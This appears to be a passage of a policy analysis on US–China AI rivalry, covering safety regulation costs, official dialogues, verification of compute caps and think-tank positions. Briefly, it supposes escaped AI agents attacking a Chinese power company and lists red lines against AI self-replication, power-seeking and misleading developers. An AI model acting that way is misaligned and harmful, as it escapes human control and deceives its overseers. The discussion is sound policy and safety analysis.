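| Large direct sales of advanced chips to China | About 2 to 1 | 8–17 months |

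The second row is Alexander's own pessimistic case, in which he has underestimated the cost tenfold and there are ten such rules. The third uses an Institute for Progress projection of the computing power each country would add in 2026, so the full loss would appear only if sales continued long enough to change the total stock. Even so, the comparison supports Alexander's complaint about people such as Sacks, who oppose safety rules because of competition with China but favour selling it chips.

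Alexander's estimate is convincing for the laws he examined, but he treats delay as a small extra cost. The 60 to 90 day wait in Amodei's proposed law could use up at least ten times as much of the lead as Alexander's 2 percent, which would make it reasonable to worry about China. Alexander also concedes that some laws could do real damage. His example is Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, which might slow AI adoption across the economy because it puts duties on schools, hospitals and small businesses that use AI.

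Some safety rules might even help the United States. SB 53 makes large developers report how they protect unreleased models, which could make theft harder. Tracking the location of chips, another idea popular with safety advocates, would help catch smugglers.

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. In 2025 that belief nearly led to a ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, which the House passed but Congress never enacted. Abiri thinks the sacrifice makes sense only if speed brings a lasting lead, regulation seriously slows innovation, and the speed gained by giving up oversight makes the country safer.

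He argues that leads don't last, pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months. Scores on public tests make the gap look smaller than it is, but the measured lag of several months supports his point. A hawk could conclude instead that a country with a short lead must not lose any of it.

His evidence on innovation comes largely from environmental regulation, where a review of the research found generally small effects on competitiveness. A rule on car exhausts is a poor guide to what a pre-release test would cost an AI company, though it is reasonable to hope that the effects of AI regulation would also be small.

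The third part of his case is the strongest. A model that helps terrorists make a biological weapon endangers Americans even if an American company built it, and winning a race does not remove that danger. He overstates the point when he writes that deregulation "guarantees" the deployment of AGI that nobody can control.

In 2026 China issued a policy on AI agents and began drafting a compulsory safety standard for them, while Washington resisted new limits. This counts against the prediction suggested by Abiri's title, that the two countries will deregulate together for fear of each other. It also counts against the claim by some American companies that their Chinese rivals face no rules.

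### Separating motive from truth

The companies may be right about China even though they profit from the argument, and critics of the race have backers too. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which Transformer's own article names as an influence on Biden's China policy. A company's interest is a good reason to check its claims, which requires finding the claim about China or about costs that each request depends on.

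| Who | What they wanted | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Looser copyright limits on training data | Chinese laboratories gain a lot from data that American ones can't use |
| American Edge Project | No patchwork of state AI laws | Complying would use up a meaningful part of the American lead |
| Scale AI and Palantir | More military spending on AI | China is gaining in military AI, and more spending would counter it |
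| Nvidia | Freedom to sell chips to China | Sales hold back China's chip industry more than they help its AI laboratories |

Alexander's figures make the second claim doubtful for the laws he examined. The evidence on Nvidia's claim is mixed but mostly unfavourable, since China has kept building its own chip industry whether or not the US government allowed sales. The other two claims could be true, but a warning about the Chinese Communist Party does not establish either.

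The same test applies to accusations about China's part in the American debate. In spring 2026 the head of the American Edge Project claimed that Chinese propaganda was trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres. The claim suited Meta, which funds the group and builds data centres. *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* (Rosen, 2026) says that in June OpenAI, which also needs data centres, reported that accounts originating in China had used its models for influence operations aimed at American debates about AI. OpenAI's interest doesn't make its finding false, but the finding doesn't show that the operations changed many minds. A resident who objects to a data centre's demand for electricity may be right even if a Chinese account has posted the same complaint.

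## Whether an agreement with China can be reached and checked

Toning down talk of a race would achieve little if the American and Chinese governments couldn't agree on anything. They have discussed AI officially since 2024 and agreed on several modest steps, none of which limits what either country builds. A limit would need rules written so that inspectors could check compliance, and Beijing would have to see some advantage in accepting it.

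### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. Chris McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, recalls that Washington sent technical experts to explain the dangers both countries faced, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. McGuire led US–China AI policy at Biden's National Security Council, so he knows the talks well but gives the American side's account. That November in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that a human, not AI, must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026).

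The official talks resumed only under Trump. After his visit to Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Two months later, the governments had announced few details (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). Bessent then met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, days before Xi's visit to Washington in September, and American officials proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security.

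The two governments have described the later meetings differently.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet next by November, and a channel for incidents | The countries "can continue their dialogue", should prevent misuse together and must keep AI under human control |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent: humans will take part in military decisions that use AI. Trump: "joint guardrails" | Closer communication on AI safety risks, with AI always under human control |

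The September accounts differ mostly in emphasis. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) gives the American version. Both governments confirmed the incident channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. But as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, nobody explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

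Even the name for the technology is unsettled. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the official Chinese report on the Shenzhen meeting, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), uses that term for Trump's remarks and "artificial intelligence" for Xi's.

The gap is wider for Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC the next day that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". That would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but neither government put it in writing, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese report doesn't mention military AI, and the White House had published no account by 20 November, according to CNA. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments would still have to decide which operations count as major and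 how much a human must do. For example, an officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets has little control over the decision.

Trump was even vaguer, telling NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal limits. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't discussed definitions (張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). On 20 November he announced the joint guardrails, again without details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

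At the summit in Shenzhen, he had also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The two positions are compatible if he objects to rules made by international bodies but would accept a bargain with Xi. Even then, the two governments would disagree over the form of an agreement, since Beijing wants the United Nations to have the main role.

The next opportunity was the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an article on a German investors' website, cites a South China Morning Post report that AI regulation would be on the agenda, alongside trade and Taiwan. As of early December, the meeting had not yet taken place.

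### Why a hotline is not a limit

According to a War on the Rocks (2026) analysis of the September agreement, the dialogue and the incident channel would not slow AI development in either country or change which one is ahead. They also include no way to check or enforce anything. The analysis therefore classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals less likely to misunderstand each other.

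Such measures have sometimes proved useful. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and Washington used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 so that Moscow would not misjudge its actions. The two countries added centres for reducing nuclear risk in 1987, and the United States and Russia extended the centres' role to cyber crises in 2013. Barack Obama used the link between the centres in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

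An AI channel could work in a similar way. Suppose escaped American AI agents attacked a Chinese power company. Chinese analysts might be unable to tell this from an attack by the US government, and a quick call could stop China from retaliating. But the call would help only if the AI company had noticed the escape and told Washington, and if Beijing believed the explanation. False alarms are another danger. War on the Rocks reports that in spring 2026 a false AI-generated intelligence report nearly "started a war" between the two countries during American operations against Iran.

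Countries can easily abandon voluntary measures. Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under one such arrangement, the Vienna Document, in 2023. Even then, other countries learn something when a government stops a practice they have come to expect.

Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official, told an Asia Society event that dialogue also helps Washington see where Chinese AI is heading and understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This use of dialogue may persuade hawks that talks are worthwhile, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say very little in them.

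### What unofficial talks have added

Scientists have gone further than their governments in Track 2 dialogues. The best known, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, has brought together senior Chinese and Western researchers, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, since October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on five red lines. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
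- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own;
- consistently mislead its developers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

At later meetings, in Venice in September 2024 and Shanghai in July 2025, participants called for research on verification and for red lines that countries could check.

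These statements are not binding. They are useful mainly because they describe dangers that experts in both countries take seriously, and do so in much more detail than the presidents have. CnAISDA's founding document also calls for red lines, so the idea has at least reached bodies that advise Beijing.

All five red lines concern what a model does or could do, which is hard for a foreign inspector to establish. An evaluator can show that a model is able to copy itself by getting it to do so, but if the attempt fails, the evaluator may just have asked in the wrong way. A treaty would therefore probably limit something easier to measure, such as the computing power that developers use to build a model.

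### Counting chips and calculations

A binding limit needs something to count, a way to inspect it and a response to cheating. The size of a training run is the usual choice:

operations = number of chips × useful operations per second per chip × seconds

An Nvidia H100 working at about 40 percent of its top speed does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A run of 10²⁴ operations would therefore take about 29,000 chip-days. A thousand H100s could finish it in a month, while 16 would need about five years.

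MIRI uses numbers like these in its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitored those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Members would move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. By the formula above, DeepSeek's V3 run was about four times the limit, so the treaty would stop development of models well below the 2026 frontier.

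The draft also restricts research, because better methods would otherwise undermine the cap. If methods improve fourfold a year, then in three years 10²⁴ operations will achieve what takes 64 times as many today. Members would have to keep lowering the threshold or stop the improvements. Inspectors can't count ideas, so the draft relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers to detect forbidden research. MIRI concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

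A higher cap is easier to verify, but it allows more powerful models and so leaves a smaller margin of safety. With 1,000 hidden chips, a government could reach 10²⁴ operations in a month, but it would need about eight years to reach 10²⁶. To get there faster, it would have to hide a much larger site and its power supply.

### How inspectors could check a training run

Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a well-known language model, sets out one method:

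1. Each chip occasionally stores a short digital fingerprint of the part of a model in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a record of how it trained the model, including the data and intermediate versions.
3. Inspectors select chips at random and compare their fingerprints with the record, repeating small parts of the training to see whether the results match.
4. Governments track the chips from the factory, so that inspectors know how many there should be.

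Random checks of chips are powerful if the inventory is complete. Suppose a developer uses 1 percent of its chips for a forbidden run and each of those chips stores evidence of it. If inspectors check 100 chips, they have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one that was used in the run. If they check 500, the chance is 99 percent. But they can't select a chip that isn't on the list. Smuggled chips are therefore a problem for an agreement as well as for export controls, and Chinese chip factories would have to report their output too.

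Much of this equipment is unfinished.

| Tool | What it could show | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity use | Where large data centres are | In use |
| Sales and customs records | Who bought the chips | In use, but they miss smuggled chips |
| On-site inspection | How many chips a site holds | Familiar from nuclear treaties, but no AI agreement provides for it |
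| Location checks on chips | Whether somebody has moved them | Early versions |
| Fingerprints stored by chips | Which training runs took place | Research |
| Checks on research into algorithms | Whether a cap still has the intended effect | No reliable technical method |

McGuire, who once worked on arms control with Russia, writes that any agreement with China on AI safety would be "impossible to verify". This is too strong, because inspectors could probably detect a giant undeclared data centre with existing methods, although they could not yet check most training runs. He also writes that China would be more likely to comply if it were far behind the United States, because it would fear that superior American AI would detect cheating. But if American AI could do that, Washington could verify an agreement, though Beijing would still need its own way to check American compliance.

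A first step could follow Brundage and Werner's Cold War precedent. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists visited each other's nuclear test sites and measured an explosion at each, to compare methods of checking a treaty that the two countries had signed in 1974 but not ratified. The treaty came into force in 1990. The United States and China could similarly open one data centre each and try to work out what the other was running. They wouldn't need to agree on a limit first, though each would worry about spying.

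Detecting a violation is useful only if the other side can respond before the violator benefits. The other side could resume its own training, cut off chip supplies or impose sanctions. MIRI's draft treaty would let members disable a dangerous project as a last resort. The treaty would then rely on the same kind of threat as MAIM, but with clearer rules about when to use it.

### How to get Beijing to agree

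Being able to verify a deal would not make China's government want one. War on the Rocks argues that neither the United States nor China is likely to accept limits soon. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, and governments are reluctant to restrict a technology whose military value is uncertain and may be very large. People who favour an eventual deal disagree about how to make one more attractive.

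McGuire wants the United States to put "maximum pressure" on China by closing every loophole in the chip controls, widening its AI lead from eight months to 18 or 24, and refusing to discuss the controls in safety talks. He thinks China worries more about falling further behind than about terrorists with AI, so if the gap were large and growing, China would value even modest limits on American AI. An agreement on these terms would require the United States to accept limits too, when its lead was largest.

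History partly supports this strategy. McGuire points out that the United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement and a partial nuclear test ban nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States then had several times as many warheads, so a large lead did not prevent agreement. But he attributes those agreements to the fear the crisis caused, and neither capped the number of weapons. The two countries first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

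Chinese strategists may draw a different lesson. In his Townhall article *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI policy, recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that the superpowers had needed more than a decade to build nuclear coordination after the crisis. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." McGuire reports that Chinese military strategists similarly argue that Soviet concessions on arms control helped cause the country's decline. If this view is common in Beijing, Chinese leaders may see an offer from a dominant America as a trap.

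In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib assume that China won't accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They propose using the threat of throttling to press China into a deal that binds both countries.

Their premise rules out the simplest kind of agreement. If both countries halve their speed, China stays just as far behind for as long as the deal lasts. Under a common ceiling, American laboratories would reach the limit first and stop, and Chinese ones would catch up some months later. China has more reason to accept a ceiling, but hawks would dislike it because it would eliminate the American lead.

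A threat of throttling also works only if Washington will lift the restrictions, or not impose them, once China agrees. McGuire's plan rules out that trade, so Beijing has less to gain from signing.

Brundage and Werner put more weight on reassurance. They expect a lead to lose value because a tenfold increase in computing power improves AI much less than tenfold. In 2025 they also thought Trump might find a deal easier than his predecessors, because he cared less about spreading a liberal world order, a long-standing source of friction with Beijing. The United States could signal good intentions by paying to fix security flaws in open-source software that everyone uses. They wanted to act before Beijing mobilised its industry, because China could probably build an enormous data centre faster than the United States.

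The weakness of this strategy is that Beijing may not believe the reassurance. Fixing shared software is useful, but a country planning to dominate its rivals might do it too. A limit on American training runs that China could check would be much more convincing, but it would already be most of the agreement the reassurance is supposed to make possible.

In November, Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the presidents met, and Xi still called for closer coordination on AI safety. Pressure and dialogue can therefore coexist. But Xi promised nothing that would require China to give up much, so the episode doesn't show that a demanding agreement would survive similar pressure. Chinese observers also don't necessarily see American policy as a sign of strength. Before the September summit, state media and commentators claimed that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared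 that China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026).

China would also have to trust that American promises would outlast Trump's presidency. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress, and Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that Trump was now less able to deliver what he had promised. A treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Trump could make an executive agreement without the Senate's approval, but the next president could abandon it just as easily.

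## Where think tanks, safety organisations and laboratories stand

Few of the organisations that advise Washington on AI have asked for a binding agreement with China, and many more have asked for tighter chip controls. Their publications from 2025 and 2026 differ on whether an American lead is a goal, whether Washington should tighten the controls, and whether it should seek binding limits with Beijing. These views are often those of an individual author rather than an institution. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the Carnegie Endowment, for example, both state that they take no policy positions.

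### Security institutes

The institutes that specialise in defence and in rivalry with China mostly want the United States to win, and they see computing power as the way to do it. *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement with Intelligence* (2025), a Lawfare article that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) carries on its site, calls for consistent enforcement more than new rules and would place intelligence experts alongside the Commerce Department's licensing staff. CNAS (2026) also calculated how many of Nvidia's H200 chips China could buy under the January rule, which capped China's purchases at half of America's. If Nvidia had sold about two million, 85 percent of them to American customers, China could buy up to 850,000.

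Allen, of CSIS, defended the export controls before a Senate subcommittee in late 2025 in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, though he called their implementation flawed. He rejects the idea that selling to China would discourage China's own industry. If America sold China nuclear submarines, he says, China would buy them, copy them and keep paying its own shipyards. But he also gives critics of the controls some useful evidence. After Washington cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018, fear of future controls led the memory-chip maker YMTC and its suppliers to put more than 800 people to work full time on replacing American technology, before any significant controls applied to YMTC.

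In *AI and the American Dream* (2026), David Feith of the Hudson Institute backed six bills in Congress covering chip sales, smuggling, remote rental, chipmaking equipment, distillation and Chinese machinery in subsidised American factories. Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator goes further on chips and would grant no licences for advanced ones. In *China’s Campaign to Steal America’s AI Edge* (2026), he told a House committee that the first country to reach recursive self-improvement would gain an advantage "that may never be closed".

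The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) took the same side in *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026). Its advocacy arm, FDD Action, wants export controls written into law so that a president can't bargain them away. At its briefing *Strengthening Export Controls* (2026), held before Trump's visit to Beijing, Craig Singleton said trading them would be "an exercise in superpower suicide". This position would rule out offering chips in return for limits on AI.

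None of these documents takes a position on binding limits, and not mentioning them in testimony about smuggling does not amount to opposing them. Some security experts do reject such limits outright, including Dodge and Hochberg (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*.

RAND's researchers are more concerned with avoiding a war on the way to AGI. Mazarr proposes that the two governments formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that America invest enough not to fall "decisively behind". Frelinger and Mueller say their strategy is meant neither to win the race nor to slow it. Others at RAND have looked at what the two countries could safely discuss. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that safety research can also help a rival. Research into how models work internally, for instance, has in a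 few cases inspired more efficient designs, which help developers who are short of chips without making their models safer.

### Technology-policy groups

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which studies risks from advanced AI, objected to the H200 rule, arguing in *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* that sales within the cap would still "dramatically improve China's capabilities". IAPS is also interested in engagement and lists a brief suggesting agenda items for dialogue. It also lists a post in which its researcher Erich Grunewald and Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, ask Congress to give the Bureau of Industry and Security more money. The post places Hammond's group on the side of stronger enforcement but does not show its view of a treaty.

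The Institute for Progress (IFP) has the most detailed programme of the three. It wants a longer American lead and tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. It also wants to use talks with Beijing to prepare ways of verifying an agreement.

### Safety organisations and laboratories

MIRI has the clearest position. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes terms that would stop both the United States and China from racing. It would also track chips in every country, which is a different policy from denying them to China.

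The Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025, in a statement that doesn't mention China. Its policy director, Brakel, had argued for cooperation with Beijing a year earlier. The Center for AI Safety is harder to classify because its director's strategy combines chip controls and economic competition with a threat to sabotage any bid for dominance, including an American one.

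Among the laboratories, Anthropic gives the clearest answers on the lead and on chips, and in his later essays Amodei also supports attempting coordination. OpenAI used China to argue for lighter regulation in March 2025, then supported the employees' call for pacing tools in July 2026. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, favoured slower development in January 2026 but doubted an international agreement was feasible. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wants to "slow geopolitical rivals" but hasn't said how.

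### Institutes that study or practise engagement

Support for dialogue with China doesn't imply support for a treaty. Sheehan, at Carnegie, thinks binding agreements are probably impossible for now and would treat one as a bonus. He would share a technique even with an adversary if it made models 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. But he doesn't want safety talks to become a negotiation over chips, and on that point he is closer to FDD than their reputations suggest.

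Several Brookings publications criticise the controls. *Ball game's over* (2026) notes that Chinese authorities had stopped domestic AI companies from buying chips that Washington had approved, and warns against a "misguided effort to keep China in a technological box". *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) argues that the race framing oversimplifies both countries' aims. Before the May summit, Hass and Chan discussed possible areas of cooperation in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*

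At Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), Xiao favours voluntary steps and objects to viewing AI governance in terms of "technological containment". The Safe AI Forum convenes the International Dialogues on AI Safety, so its row in the table is based on the dialogues' call for red lines. Concordia AI mainly explains Chinese AI safety to foreigners and foreign AI safety to China. Brian Tse's public remarks on how the two countries describe risk don't answer any of the three questions.

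Each row below gives the position in one document, so an organisation whose researchers disagree has two rows. A blank means the document does not settle the question.

| Organisation | Document | US lead a goal? | Tighten chip controls? | Binding limits with China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Lawfare article, Sept 2025 | Yes | Enforce existing rules better | |
| CSIS | Allen, late 2025 | Yes | Keep them, fix implementation | |
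| RAND | Mazarr, Feb 2026 | Don't fall decisively behind | | Pledges not to attack AI projects |
| RAND | Frelinger and Mueller, Apr 2026 | Not the aim | | Slowing AI is not the aim |
| Hudson | Feith, June 2026 | Yes | Yes | |
| Hudson | Hsu, Mar 2026 | Yes | No | |
| Silverado | Alperovitch, Apr 2026 | Yes | Yes, with no licences | |
| FDD | FDD Action, Apr 2026 | Yes | Yes, by law | |
| Institute for Progress | IFP, Aug 2026 | Yes | Yes | Prepare for them |
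| Foundation for American Innovation | Hammond's joint post, undated | | Fund enforcement | |
| IAPS | IAPS memo, Jan 2026 | | Opposes loosening | |
| Center for AI Safety | Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, Mar 2025 | Compete, without dominance | Yes | Inspections eventually |
| Future of Life Institute | Statement, Oct 2025 | | | A ban, without naming China |
| MIRI | Draft treaty, Nov 2025 | No | Track chips everywhere | Yes |
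| Carnegie | Sheehan, July 2026 | | Don't bargain over them | Probably not possible now |
| Brookings | Brookings commentary, Feb 2026 | | Loosen, if superintelligence is distant | |
| Asia Society | Asia Society essay, by May 2026 | | Yes | |
| Asia Society | Triolo's essay, 2026 | | No | |
| Safe AI Forum | Shanghai dialogue, July 2025 | | | Red lines countries can check |
| Concordia AI | Tse's remarks, 2026 | | | |
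| Tsinghua CISS | Xiao, May 2026 | Rejects a purely rival framing | Criticises containment | Voluntary measures |
| Anthropic | Anthropic, May 2026 | Yes | Yes | Dialogue |
| OpenAI | Submission to government, Mar 2025 | Yes | | |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis's remarks, Jan 2026 | | | Doubts they are feasible |
| Meta | Zuckerberg's statement, Aug 2026 | Yes | | |

### Who fears catastrophe

One difference between the safety-concerned organisations and the others is that they think an American AI system could cause the disaster. MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety clearly think so, as do Amodei, Altman and Hassabis. Sheehan and Mazarr also take loss of control seriously, though both are much less confident than MIRI that it will happen. Xiao says that many Chinese and American experts share such concerns.

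Feith, Alperovitch, Allen and the FDD briefers take part mainly as experts on China, security and chips. Feith sees Anthropic's Mythos as a warning about AI-enabled hacking, but he is more afraid that a state will use AI to track and coerce individuals. Alperovitch sees recursive self-improvement as a prize, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to deter its full automation. Some of these experts may have worries they had no occasion to mention at a hearing on export controls, but their recommendations don't depend on those worries.

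### Tight controls with talks, and divided institutes

The Institute for Progress (IFP) supports both hawkish controls and preparations for an agreement. It considers loss of control plausible but hard to measure, so it proposes thresholds for automated AI research. Above a threshold, the government would encourage companies to move people and chips from the riskiest work to safety research or applications of existing models. IFP also recommends building a data centre whose activity outsiders could verify, and discussing with China which verification methods each side would use.

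It argues that a longer lead would give America time and leverage. It puts the current lead at about eight months, cites an industry estimate that stopping distillation could add seven, and expects much tighter chip controls to add "several" more. Its best case is a lead of over two years, which would require the chip controls to add at least nine months. That is possible on its other figures, since it says that training may be getting at least ten times more efficient each year, which would make a tenfold increase in America's computing advantage worth up to about a year. But the same trend means that dangerous capabilities will eventually spread, so the institute also wants to prepare for cooperation.

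The Institute for Security and Technology also works on both sides of the debate, with one project on enforcing chip controls and another on governing recursive self-improvement. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". The Center for American Progress wants the two governments to define which threats from frontier AI would justify pacing. Like the Institute for Progress, it would prepare for a slowdown without committing either country to one yet.

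Some institutes host both sides of the argument over chip controls. At Hudson, Hsu's *Trump’s H200 Chip Shift Exposes the Real Battleground in the AI Race* called the loosening of H200 controls "a sensible judgment" and put more weight on electricity and data centres, while his colleague Feith complained of drift. The Asia Society published Triolo's case against the controls, but also *America’s Technology Siege Is Working*, which says that even older chips matter because Chinese companies need a great many decent chips to serve customers abroad. A third Asia Society publication, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, attributes past failures of cooperation partly to government agencies that couldn't follow through on what their leaders had endorsed.

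### Why organisations differ

Audience explains some of the pattern. Congress can pass laws on chips, while presidents negotiate with Beijing, so a congressional witness has good reason to discuss chips. The Institute for Progress deliberately favours measures that would be useful even if automated research proved harmless, which helps it persuade legislators who don't fear catastrophe. But audience explains people's choice of topic better than their conclusions. Chan, for example, testified at the same hearing as Alperovitch and told the committee that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI.

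Staff background is a weaker explanation. Singleton is a former diplomat, and Allen took part in official talks on AI with China's armed forces, yet both defend the controls. Mazarr, a RAND strategist, also writes for Carnegie. Experience in government or in China seems to affect which details an author notices, such as a licensing loophole or a new Chinese standard, but at both Hudson and the Asia Society, people in similar jobs have reached opposite conclusions.

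Beliefs about AI itself are the best-supported explanation for these positions, because some authors say openly that their position depends on them. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) defends looser controls by arguing that AI progress had reached a plateau. Two months later, new models were much better at hacking, which weakened that premise, but the paper is still an example of a policy position that depends on a forecast.

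A forecast of when superintelligence will arrive doesn't fully explain these positions, however. Alperovitch and MIRI both expect AI that could transform the balance of power, but they want opposite policies because MIRI doesn't think anyone could control it. Not every hawk needs such a forecast, either. FDD's briefers would still want to keep chips from Huawei and the Chinese armed forces if superintelligence never came.

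Amodei is perhaps the best individual case, since he ran the same company when he dismissed a pause in 2023 and when he proposed a slowdown in 2026. By then he had changed his view of the technology but still held the same view of selling chips to China.

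## What the split has done to coalitions

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement signed by people who now disagree about China. It called reducing the risk of human extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, although *Statement on AI Extinction* noted that no Meta executive did. The statement recommended no policy, which is partly why so many people could sign it. A hawk could read it as a reason to stay ahead of China, and a cooperation advocate could read it as a reason to stop racing.

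The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 recommended prohibiting superintelligence. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, invited the head of every leading American AI company to sign, and none did. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* he concluded that the community had increasingly split into people who would race to superintelligence safely and people who would not race. The first camp, in his account, thinks superintelligence is inevitable and wants its own company or country to build it first. He lists China as only one of the reasons for the camp's belief, along with capitalism and weak regulation, so his division doesn't quite match the one between hawks and cooperation advocates.

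Tegmark also says that those who would race tend to favour voluntary commitments, while those who would not race tend to favour binding standards like those for medicines. Amodei has since become hard to fit into this pattern, because he wants to stay ahead of China but has also proposed a law that would delay American models.

Many replies objected to the framing. One critic complained that the title prompts readers to pick a side, and argued that they would think more clearly if they treated racing as a single belief they might change. Another wrote that two incompatible strategies don't make two groups, and described the disagreement as being among "confused humans in a complex domain" who could still be persuaded. The post *Plan 1 and Plan 2* called the division counterproductive and proposed a different one.

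The most useful objection came from a reader who fitted neither of Tegmark's two camps. The reader wanted governments to try for global coordination and researchers to prepare for rushed AI development in case that failed, and thought a relatively responsible company shouldn't stop development on its own. Amodei's 2026 plan is close to this position.

Tegmark's defenders replied that the old unity mistakenly grouped people who want to prevent superintelligence, at least for now, with people who don't, and so helped the second group. That may be true of a general statement about risk. But people with different aims can still want the same law, and since 2025 they have worked together on several.

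### Chip bills and the China hawks in Congress

Safety groups and congressional China hawks first joined forces on a large scale over the GAIN AI Act, which would have made companies fill American orders for advanced AI chips before selling any to China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to Congress Keep the GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* (2025) shows how its supporters argued. Brad Carson, who signed for that advocacy group, and Oren Cass of American Compass, a conservative think tank, called the bill "America First" and complained that small American buyers waited in long queues. They also argued that if chips were as plentiful as Nvidia claimed, the company could easily serve its American customers first and the law would cost it nothing.

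The letter doesn't mention loss of control, and a bill that gave American laboratories priority was an odd one to support for anyone who wants AI to slow down everywhere.

Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, led the effort, and his office's *Senator Banks Introduces GAIN AI Act* (2025) lists the Democrats Elizabeth Warren and Chuck Schumer among the cosponsors. Banks promoted it on the podcast of Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser. Nvidia attacked supporters of the limits as "doomers", according to *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China*. The Senate passed the measure in its version of the annual defence bill, but Nvidia and the White House got it removed from the final bill. Many hawks were reluctant to fight the president over chips. Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* (2025) reported that they kept raising concerns but mostly stopped short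 of challenging his deals.

Three other bills did better in 2026.

| Bill | What it would do | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers first claim on advanced chips | Dropped from the defence bill in 2025 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, and limit remote access to advanced chips | Cleared for the final defence bill |
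| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad | Cleared for the final defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Make allies match American limits on selling and servicing chipmaking tools | Cleared for the final defence bill |

Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed on 3 December, Eastland reported the next day in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet released or passed the final text.

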